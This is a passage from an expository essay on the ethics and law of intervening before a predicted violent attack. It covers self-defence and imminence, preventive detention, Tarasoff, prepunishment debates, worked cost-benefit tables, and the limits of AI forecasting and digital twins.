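She illustrates the difference with the shipwrecked sailors in *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), who killed and ate a dying cabin boy. Even if they had to kill him to survive, killing him was not self-defence, because he was not threatening them. If he had lunged at them with a knife, they could have killed him in self-defence.

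A rule based only on necessity could also let people kill someone who has not yet formed any intention to harm them. Ferzan imagines a man who is having an affair with the wife of a jealous friend. The friend always carries a gun and draws faster than the man does. If the friend is bound to find out eventually, and the man will have no chance of defending himself then, the rule would let the man shoot his unsuspecting friend now.

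Another of her examples resembles the calculation of when to act. At first, there is a 30 per cent chance that A will try to kill B, and B has a 70 per cent chance of stopping him by acting. Later, the chance of an attack is 70 per cent, but B's chance of success is only 30 per cent. At either moment, the chance that A would attack and B stops him is 21 per cent. But if success means killing A, and B is equally likely to succeed whether or not A would have attacked, waiting reduces the chance of killing a man who would not have attacked from 49 per cent to 9 per cent.

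If an innocent man's death counts as much as B's and an attacker's death counts for nothing, the early killing does more harm than good and the later one does the opposite. Ferzan's example is therefore a strong objection to a rule based only on the defender's chances, but not to one that also includes the risk to A.

Some theorists think the aggressor's state of mind matters but don't require him to have begun an attack. Larry Alexander argues that someone who intends serious harm loses his standing to object to force once it is probable enough that he will carry out the harm. Jeff McMahan similarly argues that the intention makes the aggressor liable and that it is fair for him to bear more of the risk. Both views would protect the jealous friend, who has no such intention. Ferzan replies that an intention is hard to distinguish from a passing fancy, and that people can abandon their intentions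 at any time.

Ferzan's account can still allow force well before an attack. In an example from Robert Schopp, two hikers are crossing a desert, and one has repeatedly tried to kill the other, who is injured. The attacker walks ahead with a box of rat poison, vowing to poison the only water hole. Ferzan says the injured hiker may kill him now because his threats and earlier attempts already amount to aggression. She concedes that imminence in the ordinary sense is sometimes too strict. But once threats and past violence can count as aggression, her rule will often give the same result as a careful necessity rule.

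She would also defend Norman on the ground that, if Norman could not escape, her husband was holding her hostage, and captivity may itself justify deadly force. This argument does not obviously help Nelda Lane, because she had already left her husband. He phoned and said he would track her down and kill her and their daughter, and he told two friends of his plans. After a night of pacing, Lane drove eight miles and shot him while he slept. A Texas appeal court upheld her murder conviction.

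The woman in the running example has also moved out, so her position is closer to Lane's than to Norman's. While the man is following her or driving to her home, she can hide, change the locks or call the police, but in most states she probably could not lawfully kill him. Courts might assess her fear more fairly if they looked at his behaviour over months instead of at a single moment, as *While Dangers Gather* recommends.

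Joshua Dressler defends waiting by arguing that people are unpredictable and that predictions about the distant future are especially likely to be wrong. More accurate prediction would weaken his argument but not Ferzan's, because a person whose actions can be predicted perfectly may still not have done anything yet.

### Measures that are not punishment

Judges can impose some measures on a man who has attempted nothing. They justify these by the danger he poses, and usually require less proof than for a conviction:

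| Measure | Jurisdiction | What someone must show | Standard of proof | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency psychiatric hold | California | Danger to self or others, or inability to meet basic needs, because of a mental disorder | Probable cause | 72 hours |
| Temporary gun order | California | Significant danger in the near future | Substantial likelihood | 21 days |
| Gun order after a hearing | California | Significant danger | Clear and convincing evidence | 5 years |
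| Domestic violence restraining order | California | Past abuse | More likely than not | 5 years, renewable |
| Indefinite psychiatric commitment | United States, constitutional minimum | Mental illness and danger | Clear and convincing evidence | Until the grounds end |
| Prison for attempted murder | United States and England | Intent and sufficient conduct | Beyond reasonable doubt | Many years |

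Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard than "more likely than not" but less strict than "beyond reasonable doubt". The required proof mostly rises with the burden on the person, as the calculation predicts. A three-day hold requires less proof than indefinite commitment, and a 21-day gun order requires less than one that can last for years.

The restraining order is an exception. It can keep a man away from his home and family, and in California it also bans him from having guns. Yet it requires less proof than a gun order made after a hearing, even though the gun order covers only weapons. One justification is that a judge can establish past abuse from evidence but can only predict future danger. But the scholar Martha Mahoney, whom Ferzan cites, found that temporary orders can be very effective or extremely dangerous for the woman, depending on the abuser's motives and his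 need for control.

The law on psychiatric commitment departs further from the calculation, in which uncertain predictions make detention harder to justify and are no reason to accept weaker proof. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence for indefinite commitment. It declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric predictions are so uncertain that a state might never meet that standard.

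Danger alone is not enough to commit someone either. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the state could not keep a man in a psychiatric hospital as dangerous when he was no longer mentally ill. The state therefore could not commit a jealous man with no mental disorder, even if he were more dangerous than many patients. The suicide threats in the running example might justify an emergency hold, but only if a disorder lay behind them.

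Five years after *Foucha*, in *Kansas v. Hendricks*, the Court let Kansas detain some sex offenders after their prison sentences because of a "mental abnormality" that made them likely to offend again. The legal scholar Stephen Morse called the abnormality a makeweight justification for filling the gap between criminal and civil confinement.

Kansas has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the man is *likely* to offend. A court can be almost certain that someone is in a high-risk group even though most of the group will never offend. Staff at the Danish home, for example, could be sure of a resident's score, but even the highest score was usually not followed by severe violence. A standard of proof therefore does not set how likely the predicted act must be, and statutes rarely give that minimum as a number.

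### The duty to protect a victim

Most of these rules restrain people who intervene too soon, but the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) created liability for doing too little. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, then released him when he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

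The court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Unlike OpenAI's reporting rule in 2025, this duty does not require the violence to be imminent. The judges acknowledged that therapists would sometimes give unnecessary warnings, but thought the lives that might be saved justified that risk. This fits the calculation, since a warning usually burdens the patient much less than detention does, although it breaches his confidentiality and may make him stop treatment.

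Justice William Clark, dissenting, feared that patients would become less willing to confide in therapists, and that therapists, to protect themselves from lawsuits, would have more patients committed. If he was right, the duty would lead to more detentions even though therapists could satisfy it with a phone call.

California's legislature later narrowed the therapist's liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. Other states have different rules, and some permit a warning without requiring one. California's rule should produce fewer false alarms than the court's original one, but it gives victims less protection from patients who reveal their plans only through their actions.

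## What is owed to a person who has not yet acted?

The law limits how early anyone may intervene, but the calculation of the best moment to act has no such limit. It subtracts everyone's burdens from the harm prevented, so a night in a cell counts the same whether the person held was going to kill someone or do nothing. This equal weighting is a moral assumption, and the calculated best moment depends heavily on it.

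### Giving innocent people's burdens more weight

In the 1,000-person example, detaining 90 people a day ahead came out better than supporting everyone a month ahead or using force on 51 people at the last minute. Now suppose that each unit of burden on an innocent person counts fifty times, while the burden on future offenders counts as before. Support reaches 950 innocent people at one unit each, which now counts as 47,500. Adding 50 units for the future offenders gives a total burden of 47,550 against 30,000 units of harm avoided, so support is worth −17,550. The same method gives these results for other weights:

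| Weight on an innocent person's burden | Support, a month ahead | Detention, a day ahead | Force, at the last minute | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,000 | 38,700 | 24,800 | Detention |
| 10 | 20,450 | 30,600 | 23,000 | Detention |
| 50 | −17,550 | −5,400 | 15,000 | Force |
| 150 | −112,550 | −95,400 | −5,000 | Do nothing |

Once the weight passes about 21, the best moment to act is the last minute, because by then only one of the people the interceptor acts against is innocent. If the weight is above 125, the interceptor should never act.

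A weight of 50 is very large. Detention imposes 20 units, so wrongly detaining one person would count for 1,000, as much as letting one attack happen. This weight raises the confidence needed to justify detention from about 2 to 53 per cent, and the confidence needed to justify force from 29 to 95 per cent.

An interceptor who uses force instead of detention spares 44 innocent people from detention but accepts five or six more attacks, because force would prevent 35 attacks on average and detention would prevent 40.5. One innocent person would still suffer force, which is ten times as burdensome as detention.

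### Is there an exchange rate at all?

Livermore and colleagues relied on a weight of this kind when they cited the criminal law's preference for letting ten guilty men go free over convicting one innocent man. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a reason to vary the weight. He argues that killing someone is a greater wrong the more probable it is that the person is not liable to be killed. (A person is *liable* to a harm if, because of how he has acted, inflicting it does not wrong him.) If the same holds for detention, locking up an innocent man on 50 per cent confidence wrongs him more than doing so on 98 per cent. The weight should then be higher for early measures, when the evidence is weaker.

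Other people think that inflicting a serious harm on one person can't be justified by the number of serious harms it prevents. In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Kaiserman gives the standard example that it is wrong to kill one innocent person to prevent two others from being killed. Wrongly detaining a man is somewhat different, because the interceptor gains nothing from detaining him and would release him at once if it could tell him apart from the attackers. But it still detains people deliberately, knowing that about half of them are harmless.

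In *The basis of moral liability to defensive killing* (2005), the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan allows that averting a disaster might justify killing an innocent person, but holds that the killing would still wrong that person. If that is right, an interceptor can owe something to the people it wrongly detains even when detaining them was the best choice it had. At a minimum, it should release them as soon as the mistake is discovered, compensate them for lost work and clear their records.

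It is also hard to believe that every burden should have the same weight. At a weight of fifty, offering support to 950 harmless people counts as slightly worse than 47 attacks, even though they are free to refuse the conversation. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros distinguishes between small and large harms, in an example that Kaiserman describes. Someone can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a man into its path. Tadros thinks the push is permissible if it will only bruise the man, because he has a duty to accept a bruise to save five lives, but not if it will break his leg.

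If people have a duty to accept the burden of support, but not that of detention or force, then support is again worth 29,000, detention −5,400 and force 15,000. The best time to intervene is therefore a month ahead. So giving extra weight to innocent people doesn't always favour waiting. It counts most heavily against using a harsh measure on weak evidence, which the interceptor can avoid by using a gentler measure earlier or waiting for stronger evidence.

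### The chance to change one's mind

In a 1994 passage that Kaiserman quotes, the philosopher Saul Smilansky wrote that a would-be offender still has a "window of moral opportunity". Smilansky was objecting to punishment in advance, but his point seems to apply to any early coercion. A week before his attack, a man who has bought a knife can still throw it away. If the police detain him then, they treat his decision as already made and take away his chance to choose not to attack.

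The confidence level of a prediction already accounts for the possibility that the man will change his mind. But Smilansky thinks the man should have the chance to choose rightly, however likely he is to choose wrongly.

Waiting may not show respect. Yaffe (2011), in *Prevention and Imminence, Pre-Punishment and Actuality*, compares it to telling a young person that they may feel differently when they are older. A man who has firmly resolved to do something may find it patronising when others refuse to take him at his word. That objection is fair when someone's mind is made up, but a man who threatens suicide one day and confides in a friend the next may still be undecided, in which case his resolve on any one day is weaker evidence of what he wants.

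The woman he threatens has a more serious objection, because giving him extra time puts her at risk without her consent. In the example, if he is one of the attackers whom the interceptor would detain, waiting to use force instead raises his chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent. Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, makes a related complaint about the imminence rule, which can forbid the only defence a victim has.

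Allhoff assumes that the force is necessary. When the prediction may be wrong, an innocent man can make the same complaint in reverse, since he would spend days in a cell to make her safer. Neither of them can reasonably claim that the other should bear all the risk.

Giving him time is much easier to defend if she is safe in the meantime, for example at an address he cannot find, with officers close enough to stop him. The delay then takes police time and public money, though she still has to hide. If nobody can keep her safe, his claim to more time is weak. If he is planning an attack, he can end the danger immediately by giving up the plan, while she can do nothing to make him harmless.

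### Punishment before the crime

If predictions were certain, there would be no false positives, so giving them extra weight would make no difference. Philosophers have tested what case for waiting would remain by asking whether it could be right to punish someone before the crime, which they call *prepunishment*. They mostly set aside whether anyone could know for certain that a person will commit a crime.

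The debate began with a 1992 article by Christopher New. *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment* (Lake 2010) describes New's main example. Ben, a police officer, and Algy, a driver, both know that Algy will break the speed limit tomorrow and then leave the country, after which no one can fine him. Ben fines him today, Algy pays, and the next day Algy speeds as predicted.

New saw nothing unjust in punishing someone before they commit a crime. He agreed that it is wrong to punish someone who never commits the crime, but saw no reason to extend that rule to someone who has not committed it yet. People pay for some goods before they receive them and for others afterwards, and he thought punishment could likewise come before or after the crime. Daniel Statman pointed out in *The time to punish and the problem of moral luck* that New's position has an uncomfortable consequence, since it would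 also permit punishing people before they had formed any intention to commit the crime.

Smilansky answered New with the argument about respect, and New replied that waiting for Algy to change his mind is an empty gesture if we know that he won't. In 2007 Smilansky used the problem to argue against *compatibilists*, who believe that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. He argued that if those causes already guarantee that Algy will speed, a compatibilist has no principled reason to give Algy the chance to drive slowly.

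Lake thinks this is a problem for everyone or for no one. A time traveller could tell Ben what Algy will do even if nothing determines Algy's choice, so the difficulty comes from knowing the future and has little to do with causes. A compatibilist can also say that Algy can still drive slowly, in the sense that he would if he chose to.

Lake has two objections of his own, and both would hold even if it were certain that Algy would speed. Algy still sees it as up to him whether he speeds tomorrow, so he cannot be expected to find a fine today reasonable. And once he has paid, he may feel entitled to speed, which defeats one of the purposes of punishment.

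Kaiserman concludes that nothing is wrong with prepunishment, at least in principle. He argues that people can deserve things because of what they are going to do. For example, a soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission seems to deserve praise before he sets off, and if he backs out, we may feel that he never deserved it.

He also tests whether advance punishment could deter anyone. Suppose that of every 100 murderers, the authorities can punish 60 afterwards, 20 only beforehand, and 20 not at all. If they punish people only after the crime, a would-be murderer faces a 60 per cent chance of punishment. If they also punish the 20 in advance, the chance rises to 80 per cent. But a man with his finger on the trigger who has not yet been punished knows that he is not one of those 20, so his chance is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. The authorities could produce the same 75 per cent by sending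 those 20 people a letter instead of punishing them, since anyone who received no letter would also know that he was not one of the 20. Kaiserman concedes this but argues that advance punishment would still do more to discourage people earlier, before they come close to committing a crime.

Yaffe holds that a punishment is just only if the person actually commits the crime. Most people think of the past as fixed and the future as not yet real. If they are right, Ben is punishing Algy for something that does not exist, even if it is certain to happen. Philosophers disagree about this view of time, and Yaffe thinks judges should not gamble on the answer. He adds that punishment is just only if the offender can own the act as his. Yaffe thinks someone can dread what he will do tomorrow but cannot yet feel guilty about it. Kaiserman replies that people do say they regret what they are about to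 do, and can be sincere.

Neither side of the dispute gives an interceptor much justification for punishing anyone. New and Kaiserman defend punishment only where the crime then takes place, and a successful interceptor prevents it. Yaffe thinks that if the punishment itself prevents the crime, it is no better than punishing the innocent. The prisoners in *The Minority Report* are held for crimes that their detention prevented, so even New's argument would not justify their camp.

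Someone who can still stop a crime can't be certain that it will happen. Kaiserman avoids this problem by supposing that Ben could stop Algy from speeding only by grossly excessive means, such as lifelong imprisonment, so Ben decides to let him speed. That may be sensible for speeding, but nobody could justify letting a murder go ahead in order to punish it in advance.

### Waiting when the act is certain

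Prevention needs a different justification from punishment because it always burdens someone for an act he has not committed. Yaffe nevertheless thinks there is a reason to delay some preventive measures, even when the act is certain. His argument covers harms that we justify partly by saying the person would have deserved them, such as killing a man who was about to commit murder.

Yaffe compares two outcomes. In one, a man commits a crime and then suffers the harm he deserves for it. In the other, he suffers the same harm beforehand and never commits the crime, so he does not deserve it. Preventing the crime may be worth that injustice, but we should keep the injustice as small as we can. Yaffe thinks it is smallest when the man has come as close as possible to committing the crime.

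Yaffe himself raises the good objection that a harm the man does not deserve stays undeserved however close he came to acting. In the same way, a red shirt resembles red trousers more than a green shirt does, but it is no use to someone who needs trousers. Yaffe answers that people can feel something like guilt about a wrong they are about to commit, and much less about a distant one. He admits that this answer rests on his own introspection, supported only loosely by research showing that people value rewards far more once they are very near.

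This seems a weak reason to let a killer come closer. Yaffe treats it as one value among several, and accepts that killing an abusive man in his sleep may be justified even though his attack is not imminent. The argument gives no reason to delay offering support, because nobody justifies support by saying that the person would have deserved it.

### Becoming liable to preventive force

A man who is liable to be stopped has much less to complain about than an innocent one, so the burden on him can reasonably count for less, but it should still count for something. Arneson (2018), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, says that a person may kill a villainous attacker to save his own life, but surely not a billion such attackers.

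Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable to defensive force. In *Culpable Aggression*, Ferzan (2012) argues that defensive force does not wrong an aggressor who has formed an intention to kill without justification or excuse, if the defender must kill him to survive. This seems to go further than her earlier view that aggression requires an act. She argues the same about someone who, without justification or excuse, knowingly behaves in a way that may make the defender believe these conditions are met. A man who sends his former partner death threats as a cruel joke would be a false positive, but he would have helped to cause the mistake. The burden on him should probably count for less than the burden on a man who merely resembles people who commit the crime.

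Ferzan extends the idea from self-defence to the state. In *Beyond Crime and Commitment* (2011), she looks for a way to restrain people who are dangerous but neither mentally ill nor yet guilty of a crime. Legislatures have tried to do this by criminalising early steps that deserve little or no punishment. She proposes *liability to preventive interference*, under which the state may stop a person once he begins a course of criminal conduct. In *Danger* (2012), Alexander and Ferzan call such people "responsible but dangerous" and use the same reasoning to defend restrictions on their liberty.

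Six months before the attack, the man in the running example is controlling and resentful. On this view, the danger of a future killing would not yet make him liable to restraint, though he might already be guilty of something else. A week before the attack, he is following his former partner and has bought a knife, which looks much more like the start of a crime. His liability changes between those dates because of what he has done, regardless of any change in the interceptor's confidence. Katz (2022), in *Preempting Oneself*, asks whether society may detain people when it has only statistical evidence that they are dangerous. Ferzan's approach implies that it may not, even if the statistics are very good.

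Kaiserman would allow more if the future wrong were known for certain. In his example, A is about to punch V, who can protect himself only by pulling B in front of him. V also knows that B will punch him tomorrow, although B does not yet intend to. Kaiserman thinks V may use B as a shield, because B will soon owe him some protection to make up for that assault. Many readers will probably hesitate over this, since B has not done or planned anything wrong. Kaiserman also points to contract law, which in many places lets a customer sue as soon as it is clear that a supplier will not deliver. But such a supplier has often already announced that he won't deliver, and some judges treat the announcement as a breach in itself.

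### Prevention that does not punish

If the state may restrain the man without punishing him, the restraint should end when the danger does. Ferzan (2011) argues in *Inchoate Crimes at the Prevention/Punishment Divide* that a preventive system can take account of how long he has held an intention, whether it depends on something else happening, and whether he has given it up. Criminal law handles these questions badly. Someone who intends to attack only if his former partner wins custody of their child may need watching around the time of the hearing but hardly at all before then.

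A person who is restrained but has committed no crime has done nothing to deserve the hardships of prison, so he should keep his job, privacy and visitors as far as safety allows. He also needs some way to show that he is no longer dangerous.

Calling a measure preventive can weaken these protections. Daskal's *Pre-Crime Restraints* examines American financial sanctions linked to terrorism, the government's No Fly List, and rules about where sex offenders may live and work. Because courts see such measures as preventive, none of the criminal law's procedural protections apply. Ferzan thinks a preventive system could, in principle, offer them. A man barred from flying by mistake needs to know what he is accused of and have someone independent check it, even if the ban is not considered a punishment.

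### A talk, a hidden nudge and a physical block

Whether a measure respects a person's choices also depends on how it works. Suppose a friend urges the man, six months ahead, to accept that his partner is leaving. He can hear the friend's reasons, argue with them or walk away. If Smilansky is right that he should have the chance to choose well, a good talk improves that chance more than waiting silently does. The same words from a police officer at the door may feel more like a threat, and if he is afraid to refuse an offer of help, he isn't accepting it voluntarily.

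A *nudge* steers people by changing how their options appear to them, without forbidding any. A hidden nudge might be a navigation app that keeps routing him away from her street, or a shop's website that puts kitchen knives at the bottom of his search results. Such nudges burden him so little that the calculation would favour using them very widely. But he cannot contest a nudge he does not know about. If he is innocent, he may never learn that anyone judged him dangerous, so he cannot correct the mistake.

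Lake and Yaffe both think that a person must be able, at least in principle, to see the sense of his punishment. A similar test is useful here, which is whether the interceptor could tell him about the nudge afterwards and defend it. A barrier on a bridge passes easily because it is in plain view and treats everyone alike. A secret measure aimed at one man might pass if the evidence was good and the measure was brief. Since he cannot challenge it at the time, someone independent should challenge it for him.

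Physically stopping a would-be killer at the last second leaves him free for longest. He makes the whole decision himself, and the person who catches his arm prevents only its effect on the intended victim, so this interferes with his choices less than a week in a cell would. But it may injure him badly, and by then he has tried to kill someone, with all the guilt and punishment that follow. If a friend talks him out of it earlier, he avoids all of that. Anyone who cares about him as well as his victim therefore has a strong reason to speak early, even if a guard is certain to stop him later.

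The interceptor can tell the man about the harm it predicts and offer him help, then leave him at liberty while keeping protection ready for the woman he might harm. This respects him more than secretly steering him would, and burdens him less than early detention. It will not suit every case, because a man who knows that others suspect him may hide his preparations, which puts her at greater risk.

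## Does superhuman prediction remove the trade-off?

Offering help early while keeping protection ready makes sense when nobody is sure what the man will do. An interceptor that was sure of the attack six months ahead would seem to have a much easier task. It could ask a friend to talk to him while he is still only resentful, find him treatment, and help his partner move to a flat he does not know about. It would leave alone the other controlling men who were never going to attack.

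In the general formula, waiting can help because the interceptor learns more or because a better measure becomes available. An interceptor that is already certain the man will act has nothing more to learn about that, and if the gentle measures work, it should use them at once.

There is some evidence that more skill gives a forecaster more lead time. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that the best forecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

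### The 1,000-person example with perfect prediction

Suppose the interceptor can tell a month ahead exactly which 50 of the 1,000 people will offend. Support, detention and force work as well as before.

| Moment | Measure | People affected | Acts prevented | Total burden | Net value | Net value before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month ahead | Support | 50 | 30 | 50 | 29,950 | 29,000 |
| A day ahead | Detention | 50 | 45 | 1,000 | 44,000 | 38,700 |
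| The last minute | Force | 50 | 35 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 24,800 |

No innocent person bears any burden, but the best time to act is still a day before the attack. Support fails in 40 per cent of cases however well the interceptor chooses whom to support, so 20 of the 50 attacks would still happen, compared with five under detention.

Perfect prediction slightly strengthens the case for waiting. It adds 5,300 units to the value of detention, mostly because the interceptor no longer misses five of the offenders. It adds only 950 to the value of support, which was already light enough to offer to everyone. Support would now have to prevent more than about 88 per cent of the acts to be the best choice, up from 79 per cent.

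The best moment does move for an interceptor that counts innocent people's burdens fifty times over, from the last minute to a day ahead.

The interceptor could also detain the 50 people a month ahead. If it then had to hold them until the danger passed, at 20 units per person per night for 30 nights, the burden would be 30,000 units and the net value only 15,000.

If the interceptor can use all three measures in turn, it should still start with support. Support prevents 30 acts, detention prevents 18 of the other 20, and force prevents 1.4 of the last two on average. The sequence is worth 48,550 units, compared with about 45,600 under ordinary prediction.

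These results depend on the assumption that better prediction does not change the measures. An organisation that had been supporting 1,000 people could give each of the 50 about twenty times as much attention, which might raise the success rate above 60 per cent. But it might achieve little with men who refuse to talk to anyone. The example also assumes that the interceptor knows who will attack but not why, and that the men do not react to being singled out.

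When help is very scarce, spending money to provide more of it usually does more good than spending it to choose more carefully who gets help. This is a theoretical result by Juan Carlos Perdomo, a computer scientist, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes.

### How accurate would the interceptor have to be?

Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 will commit a certain attack, and we want 90 per cent of the people flagged to be future attackers. Even if the interceptor flags every attacker, it can flag at most about 1 innocent person in 900,000. In a population of 10 million, it would flag the 100 attackers and about 11 other people. The 99 per cent accurate test described earlier flags 1 innocent person in 100, which is about 9,000 times that limit.

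The requirement is much easier to meet in a group with a higher base rate:

| Share of the group who will attack | Innocent people the interceptor may flag |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 900,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 890 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 81 |

An interceptor that watches only men who are following a former partner can therefore tolerate a much higher error rate than one that watches a whole country. But it has to wait until the men start following someone, and by then some early measures are no longer available.

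Gentle measures don't need 90 per cent confidence. With the burdens and success rates in the 1,000-person example, support is worth offering if more than 1 in 600 of the people flagged would attack. Across the whole population, the interceptor could meet that threshold while flagging up to 1 in 170 innocent people. The limit would be about 1 in 2,300 for detention and about 1 in 40,000 for force. The suicide algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed wrongly flagged about 1 person in 20. Prediction would have to improve a great deal to justify even offering support across the whole population, though much less than it would to reach 90 per cent confidence.

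### Undecided people and chance events

Even a superhuman interceptor may be unable to predict with confidence whether a man will attack if he has not yet decided. His decision might depend on something his partner says to him next month, so the best possible forecast today might be a 30 per cent chance that he attacks.

With a forecast of 30 per cent, waiting becomes useful again. In the example, supporting this man now is worth 179 units. Waiting until the day before and detaining him only if he has decided to attack is worth 264 units, provided he has made his decision by then and the interceptor can tell what it is.

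Studies of how well people's lives can be predicted give some idea of these limits. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers used data on American children from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family faced material hardship. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all 160 submitted models performed poorly. The usual score, R², is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best R² for grades was 0.19, although the researchers had 12,942 pieces of information about each child.

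Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error arises because people who look identical in the data turn out differently. Learning error arises because the model has misjudged the average outcome for people with those data. Better algorithms reduce only the learning error. Recording more about each person can reduce the irreducible error, but it makes the averages harder to learn unless the data also cover many more people.

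One boy, called Charles in the study, reported grades averaging 1.75 when the best model had predicted 3.15. He was attending an online school from the basement that term and often played video games there. His mother found out and moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. Nobody could have recorded these events when he was nine. A superhuman interceptor might foresee some later events, such as a death after a long illness, but it would also have to model the people around him.

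Scores were also low for outcomes beyond those six. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The typical gain over a model with a single variable was only 0.01. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight, household income and whether the child's parents were married to each other. For outcomes that the teenagers reported themselves, including how often they had sold drugs, the median R² was 0.01.

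The invented day-ahead evidence in the 1,000-person example has an R² of about 0.42, and very few of the 484 outcomes reached that. But the forecasts of those outcomes covered six years, and Lundberg and colleagues suggest that forecasts over a very short period, such as a day, may be an exception. The findings also come from half of the sample, and the researchers plan to check them against the other half.

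Births are another test, because some of the chance involved can be measured. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. The best model using official records on the whole population identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of the people it picked had one. The best survey model identified 66 per cent, and 91 per cent of its picks were right.

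The survey model did well largely because people had said whether they intended to have children. A simple model that used only these answers beat most of the entries. This suggests that evidence of what a man intends may predict violence better than decades of records about him. But few people lie in a survey about wanting a baby, whereas a man who plans to kill someone has good reason to hide it.

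Sivak and colleagues also simulated the chance involved in conception and pregnancy. In the survey sample, a model given everyone's age, partnership and intentions would still have found only 83 to 99 per cent of the people who had a child, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. An attack can also depend on chance. If it requires five independent conditions, such as the man's car starting and her being at home, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being met, the probability of the attack is 59 per cent even if he has made up his mind.

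### What AI can forecast now

AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting public events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test, depends on an extrapolation because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

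In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved thinks AI is now close to human performance, but compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that some of the ForecastBench questions meant to test judgement, such as whether July would be the warmest on record, can be answered from databases. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

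An interceptor needs to forecast what a particular person will do. News reports and official statistics contain a lot of information about elections and temperatures, but almost none about whether a particular man will attack his former partner.

Researchers are also using language models to imitate individuals. They give the model a person's earlier answers to surveys or interviews and ask it to predict that person's other answers. Such a model is called a *digital twin*. These are some of the results:

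| Source | What the twins predicted | Result with rich personal data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), on earlier work by Park and colleagues | Answers to a general social survey | 0.86 | 0.74 with demographic data only |
| The same | Choices in economic games | 0.66 | None given |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) | Answers across many studies | 0.748 | 0.746 with demographic data only, 0.629 at random |

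Park and colleagues scored their twins relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others. The twins did better with interviews and surveys than with demographic data alone. In one experiment in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), neither the real participants nor the twins built from interviews showed a significant effect, but the twins built from demographic data did.

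In the *Funhouse Mirrors* study, by contrast, a person's full data added almost nothing to facts such as age and sex. Similarly, in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), many models' predictions for personality tests stayed close to the population average. A twin like that could predict that no one would attack and be right about 99,999 people in 100,000, but it would be useless because it would never identify an attacker.

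People are not perfectly consistent either. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports digital twins that were right 71.7 per cent of the time, about 87.7 per cent of the human benchmark. This implies that people matched their own earlier answers only about 82 per cent of the time.

None of these studies tested whether a model can predict one person's crime. A man's survey answers might help show that he is angry or controlling, but many angry and controlling men never kill anyone. AI may soon forecast next year's murder rate very well and still be unable to identify who will commit the murders.

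### When a forecast changes what happens

In the 1960s the philosopher Michael Scriven described a person who wants to prove a predictor wrong. He does the opposite of any prediction he learns or can work out for himself, so that prediction cannot be correct, even if the predictor has complete information about him. The predictor can avoid this by keeping the prediction secret, but an interceptor that wants to warn him or offer him help may have to reveal it.

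*Performative prediction* is the general name for forecasts that affect what they forecast. Before the Second World War, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on any forecast they trusted. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), three later scholars replied that a correct forecast can still exist if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome.

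Suppose the probability that a man attacks is 80 per cent if the interceptor announces a risk of zero, and falls by 6 points for every 10 points of announced risk, because the police respond more strongly. An announcement of 50 per cent is then correct, because it lowers the probability by 30 points, from 80 to 50. But if the man is like Scriven's contrarian, and attacks whenever the announced risk is below 50 per cent and never otherwise, no announcement is correct, because the probability jumps from 100 per cent to zero when the announced risk reaches 50.

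Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, regardless of how the predictions affect them, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable. A forecast can be accurate but useless. If the interceptor tossed a coin each day to decide whether to tell the contrarian 49 or 51 per cent, the contrarian would attack on about half the days. The forecasts would be right on average but would not prevent anything.

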